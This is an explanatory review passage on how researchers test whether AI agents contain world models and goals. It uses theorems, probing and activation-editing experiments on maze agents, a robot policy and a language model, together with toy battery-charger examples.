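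The agent was a recurrent network trained by a model-free method. In a new arena, it first explored widely and then returned to food patches by direct routes, preferring patches where it had met fewer predators. A simple decoder could use the network's activity to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. The researchers see this as evidence of implicit planning.

Decoding an agent's destination from its network is weaker evidence than the interventions on the DRC. An agent at the edge of the arena will probably be nearer the middle later, so its present position alone gives some information about where it will be. To show that the network stores a destination and acts on it, researchers would have to change the decoded destination and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

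The prediction also worked only in agents given the extra training task of reporting their own current position. Without this task, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. Reward alone had therefore not been enough to produce the information about future position that the decoder found in the other agents.

### Whether competence requires a model

These experiments examine one network at a time. A proof that every competent agent must have a model of its environment would be more general. *General agents contain world models* recounts the opposite view, proposed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly.

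The best-known result against Brooks's view is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose a regulator responds to the same state of the system in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could reduce the variation by always using one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, the second response is an unnecessary complication. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

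That is much less than most people mean by a model. The table charger has exactly one action for each charge level, so its table is a model of the battery in this sense, but it contains no information about how much charge recharging adds. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's state.

Control engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. If a feedback controller eliminates the error completely despite some type of disturbance, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a mechanism that can produce the same type of signal as the disturbance.

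For example, suppose a charger can add any amount at each step, and adds half of the shortfall below 50. If the battery drains by 1 per step, the charge settles at 48, where half the shortfall equals the drain. If a lamp raises the drain to 3, the charge settles at 44. To hold the charge at exactly 50, the charger would have to keep adding 3 when there was no shortfall, so it needs an internal state that can hold a constant value. A running total of past shortfalls could serve as this state, and that total is the charger's internal model of a constant drain.

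The table charger is exempt because it only keeps the charge near 50 and never eliminates the error. Even a controller that meets the conditions needs to model only the disturbance. It doesn't have to predict or compare the results of its actions.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps choosing well across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model (a model of which things affect which). The theorem assumes that the agent receives a description of each change, that the best decision depends on the circumstances, and that decisions don't affect the outcome through other variables in the environment. The table charger has no input for such descriptions, and it kept pressing the same buttons after the tester swapped their effects, so the theorem doesn't apply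 to it.

*General agents contain world models* covers goals that take many steps. It assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent always sees the current state. The agent takes a goal as an input, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. A tester can then work out from its choices the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

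√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The battery's two rules involve no chance, so P is always 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a faulty charger works only 70% of the time. The tester asks the agent to press "recharge" ten separate times at a charge of 40, and to indicate by its first action whether it is aiming for at most k successes or for more than k. An agent that always picks the more likely option aims for more than k when k is 6 or less. It switches at k = 7, because the probability of seven or fewer successes is about 62%. The tester can infer from the switch that the charger works about 70% of the time.

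Choosing partly at random doesn't hide this knowledge. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves a similar bound for agents that choose this way, if their failure rate is below one half. It also proves that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

Both theorems rule out a competent general agent whose policy contains no information about how its environment works, but neither shows that the agent plans. The proofs recover the model from the agent's choices, so they would apply equally to a table that listed a good action for every history and every goal.

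The table charger is exempt from these theorems because it has one goal and can't accept another. The larger table, with an entry for every combination of charge and set point, accepts 101 set points but no sequences of subgoals. A separate theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, a tester can't derive useful bounds on the environment's probabilities from its choices, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. The planning charger also looks only one step ahead, so a tester couldn't use these theorems to prove from its choices that it has a model, even though an engineer could open it up and read the two rules.

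## Finding and altering the goal inside the network

An engineer who opened the planning charger could read its goal as well as its model, because it stores the number 50. A trained network has no labelled number to read, but it may have activity that does the same job. Looking for a goal is different from looking for a plan. When Bush and colleagues edited the routes stored in the Sokoban network, they changed how the agent reached its boxes or targets, but the targets themselves stayed the same. To attribute a goal, researchers have to find what represents the target, and then test whether the agent uses it:

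1. Decode the target by finding activity that changes when the target changes.
2. Replace this activity, while the network runs, with the activity that would go with a different target. The input stays the same.
3. Check that the agent now pursues the new target, and does so about as well as if the target had really changed.
4. Make random changes of the same size, which should not redirect the agent.

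Checking the agent's skill after an edit matters because the edit may have only damaged the network. If the agent stops reaching its old target and just wanders about, it has not acquired a new goal.

### Why decoding is not enough

Suppose the planning charger had a screen that displayed its set point. Anyone could read the goal from the screen with perfect accuracy, but changing the displayed number to 30 would not affect the battery.

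*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives two further reasons to be careful with an accurate probe. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the target, and a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) adds that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, and that researchers disagree about whether to prefer simple probes or whichever probes perform best.

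*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the activity probes can read in image networks that count objects is not always the activity the networks use. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activity for the objects, but replacing that activity no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing it did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the activity being probed.

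Another way to test whether an agent uses information about a goal is to erase that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that the edit must be complete, removing all the information, and selective, leaving everything else alone. If some of the information remains, a goal that the agent uses may seem to have no effect. If the edit also removes something else, the agent's behaviour may change for an unrelated reason.

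### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this kind of editing on one of the maze agents that had learned to find cheese near the upper right corner. They first studied its behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it was not simply heading for the corner. They could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese by using three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese and the straight-line distance between the two. A good route planner would ignore the straight-line distance because walls block the way, but leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, so its role in the prediction is weak evidence about how the agent chooses.

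About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. In each of 200 mazes, they then replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

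The researchers could also write in a target by hand. They raised a single number, out of 32,768, in one of the channels, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the t moves that lead directly to the square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

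An agent with a 0.695 probability of making the right move at each step would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time. The averages also combine very different results, since squares near the route to the upper right corner were much easier to target than squares far from it. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

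A comparison with random channels gave only modest support. The researchers again copied activity between mazes and averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese mattered mainly for the channels that track it. But copying those channels had an effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information too. The small percentages are less worrying, because an average over all squares can be small even when the change is large at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

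Whether these edits changed the agent's goal is also debatable. Raising a number at another square is much like moving the cheese there, which changes the agent's information about where the cheese is but not what it seeks. Another edit supports this reading. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, but adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the edits had mostly altered a belief.

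The researchers came closer to altering a desire with a similar edit for the upper right corner. The edit made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The experiments show that the agent uses an internal representation of the cheese's position to choose its moves, as the process view requires, but they don't show whether it plans a route to that position.

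### Changing one word of an instruction

According to *AxBench* (2025), researchers had altered the activity of language models to control their output before the maze experiments, and interpretability researchers adopted variations of this approach for AI safety from late 2023. *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) applied it to π0.5, a robot policy that controls an arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction is to pick up the black bowl on the stove, and another black bowl sits on a wooden cabinet. The researchers left the instruction unchanged but replaced the network's internal features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet".

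They found these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) had used the same tool because earlier researchers struggled to alter maze features they found with linear probes.

The table shows how many of 20 runs completed the new task after an edit in the network's first layer. In the last column, the researchers replaced the old word's features with random features instead of the new word's, and repeated this with three random choices.

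| Old target → new target | 16 features per word | Up to 64 features per word | 16 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on stove → bowl on cabinet | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Bowl on cabinet → bowl on stove | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Soup → dressing | 20 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Cream cheese → soup | 19 | 0 | 5–14 |
| Ketchup → barbecue sauce | 20 | 10 | 0–1 |
| Butter → tomato sauce | 16 | 19 | 3–4 |

With the new instruction and no edit, the robot completed these tasks in 19 or 20 of 20 runs, so the best edits barely reduced its skill. Across all the edits the researchers tried, the robot completed the old task in 89% of the runs where it did not complete the new one, so damage is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

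The results are less impressive as a general method. The best number of features varied from scene to scene, and with cream cheese and soup, even random edits often worked. Edits made with a second type of autoencoder were mostly no better than random ones. The researchers also had to choose their scenes carefully, because in one set of tasks the robot succeeded in 61 of 100 runs without any instruction, so its choice of target there evidently didn't depend much on the words.

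An edit in the first layer is also much like retyping the instruction, so its success mainly shows that the robot follows instructions, just as the charger with the larger table follows whatever set point it receives. Edits in later layers give more evidence of where the goal goes. Perales Valdes and Garg replaced the target word's activity at each layer of an 18-layer network, numbered from 0. This still redirected the robot at layer 6 when the instructions differed in the location of the bowl, but only up to layer 2 when they differed in the object. When they also replaced the activity for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, edits worked up to layer 13. By then the goal seems to have spread from the word that named it into what the network stores about the scene.

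### Training a classifier to recognize goals

The maze and robot experiments each began with a known candidate for the target. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted to find out whether a system is goal-directed at all, whatever its goal. They generated some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well by it. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of belonging to the second group, its goal-directedness is

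G = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 has a score of 4, so it is four times as likely to come from optimizing a random reward as from picking actions at random. A stricter version compares ordinary random rewards with *sparse* ones, which are close to zero almost everywhere. An agent should need to look further ahead to do well on a sparse reward.

Xu and Rivera applied this idea to language models by training copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others from a single random token, as a stand-in for sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, rating those trained on one token as the sparsest, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on every token.

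Rajcic and Søgaard object that a classifier of this kind depends on its makers' examples of goal-directed systems. The makers hope it will generalize from these examples, but without exact criteria for having a goal, it is hard to check whether it does. The objection is serious for the language-model experiment, because the classifier learned to recognize a way of training, and nobody showed that training on one token per text makes a model more goal-directed. A probe for the position of the cheese is easier to check, because that position is visible.

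Some of Xu and Rivera's own checks also went badly. They trained agents on a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, and gave classifiers each agent's full list of actions. Policies produced with the help of a tree search scored no higher than the policies the search had started from. Someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour could accept that, since the classifiers saw only actions. Such a person would find it harder to accept that the ratings stayed about the same when the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Xu and Rivera call these experiments inconclusive and acknowledge that they had no independent standard of goal-directedness to check against.

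### A language model's map of its grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that 75% of GPT-OSS-20B's wasteful moves were towards a useless key. It also tested the model on grids where two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them contained such a key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

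The researchers then tested whether the model's activity contained a map of the grid. They used probes to predict what was in each square, such as the agent, the goal or a wall, from the model's activity for three tokens just before it began its written reasoning. A nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on grids of 11 by 11 squares. A linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids, so the researchers infer that the network stores the map in a nonlinear form. The nonlinear probe received only the network's activity, so its information must have come from the network, but the probe may have combined scattered cues into a map that the network itself never forms.

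The decoded maps were blurred. The probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal, though its best guess was on average less than two squares from the true position. This suggests that some of the model's mistakes might come from a poor map and not from failing to pursue the goal. To check this, the researchers worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On these maps, 82.5% of all the model's moves were optimal, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid.

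Going by the second figure, the decoded map seems to explain more than half of the mistakes, but other results in the same paper weaken this evidence. On average, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicts its behaviour better than the decoded map does. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. Some mistakes could also fit the map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a mistake can easily look sensible on a map that puts the goal in the wrong place. Consistent with this, the share of mistakes that the map explained was highest (88.4%) in the most open grids where the model made any, and lowest (37.4%) in mazes.

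The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% after it. Another decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. The model seems to have turned information about the grid into a choice of move. Before reasoning, the second decoder also predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, though random guessing is a low standard because an agent in a corridor usually repeats its last move.

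To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers made pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. They copied activity from one grid into the model's run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it when the activity came from the text of the grid or from the token just before the answer. In 144 further attempts, both grids called for the same move and the model always chose it, so copying did not in itself disrupt the model's choice.

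Replacing every layer's activity for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. It confirms that the model's move depends on the grid, but it doesn't identify a part that represents the goal. The researchers leave the causal links open. The decoded map shows that the model has information about the goal square's location, but it would have that from merely reading the grid. For stronger evidence, they would have to move the goal in the model's activity alone and see the model head for the new square over several moves.

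Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried more precise edits on the same model, in a grid with a key and a locked door. They added a pattern associated with a particular move to the model's activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. The model then made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random edit of the same size. When they replaced all the activity over those tokens with activity from another decision, the model made the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

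Editing the written reasoning worked far better. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched its choice if it had until then given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. The written text evidently does much to determine the next move, at least in this model. But these edits promoted a move rather than a target. To test the goal, researchers could change its coordinates wherever they appear in the reasoning and check whether the model goes to the new square.

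### Editing the chargers

A tester can retarget either charger, but the planning charger is easier to retarget than the table charger. Moving the level from 50 to 30 requires changing one number in the planner, compared with 20 entries in the table. This seems to fit the idea that the planner has a goal and the table doesn't.

An editable goal does not imply a planner. Suppose another charger stores a single number and follows the rule "recharge below 50". It behaves exactly like the table charger and predicts nothing. The number is easy to decode, and if the engineer changes it to 30, the charger lets the charge fall and then keeps it between 29 and 33, as well as before. Similarly, the maze agent and the robot may use their targets to plan, or they may follow some rule that refers to those targets.

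The timed charger shows why the tester also has to check skill carefully. Suppose the engineer stops its clock for 20 steps at a charge of 50. The battery drains to 30, the clock restarts, and the charge cycles between 28 and 32. The planning charger would produce the same record if someone changed its set point to 30. Only a further disturbance, such as the lamp, would show that the timed charger isn't regulating the new level either.

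To look for a planner, a tester could edit a prediction instead of the target. If the planning charger's model predicted that recharging takes the charge from c to c + 10 instead of c + 4, the charger would let the charge fall to 45 and then keep it between 45 and 49. The charger that recharges below 50 has no prediction to edit. This change in behaviour would not be enough to show that an agent plans, because the charger with the formula c + 1.5 < 50 would behave the same way if someone changed the 1.5 to 4.5. The tester would also have to find the two predicted charge levels inside the agent and show that it compares them.

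A failed edit is also inconclusive. Changing one entry in the table charger barely affects the level it holds, even though the table regulates the battery just as well as the one-number rule. Similarly, if a network stores its target in many places, changing one of them may have no visible effect. GPT-OSS-20B's resistance to single-layer edits is therefore compatible with both a goal spread across its layers and no stored goal at all.
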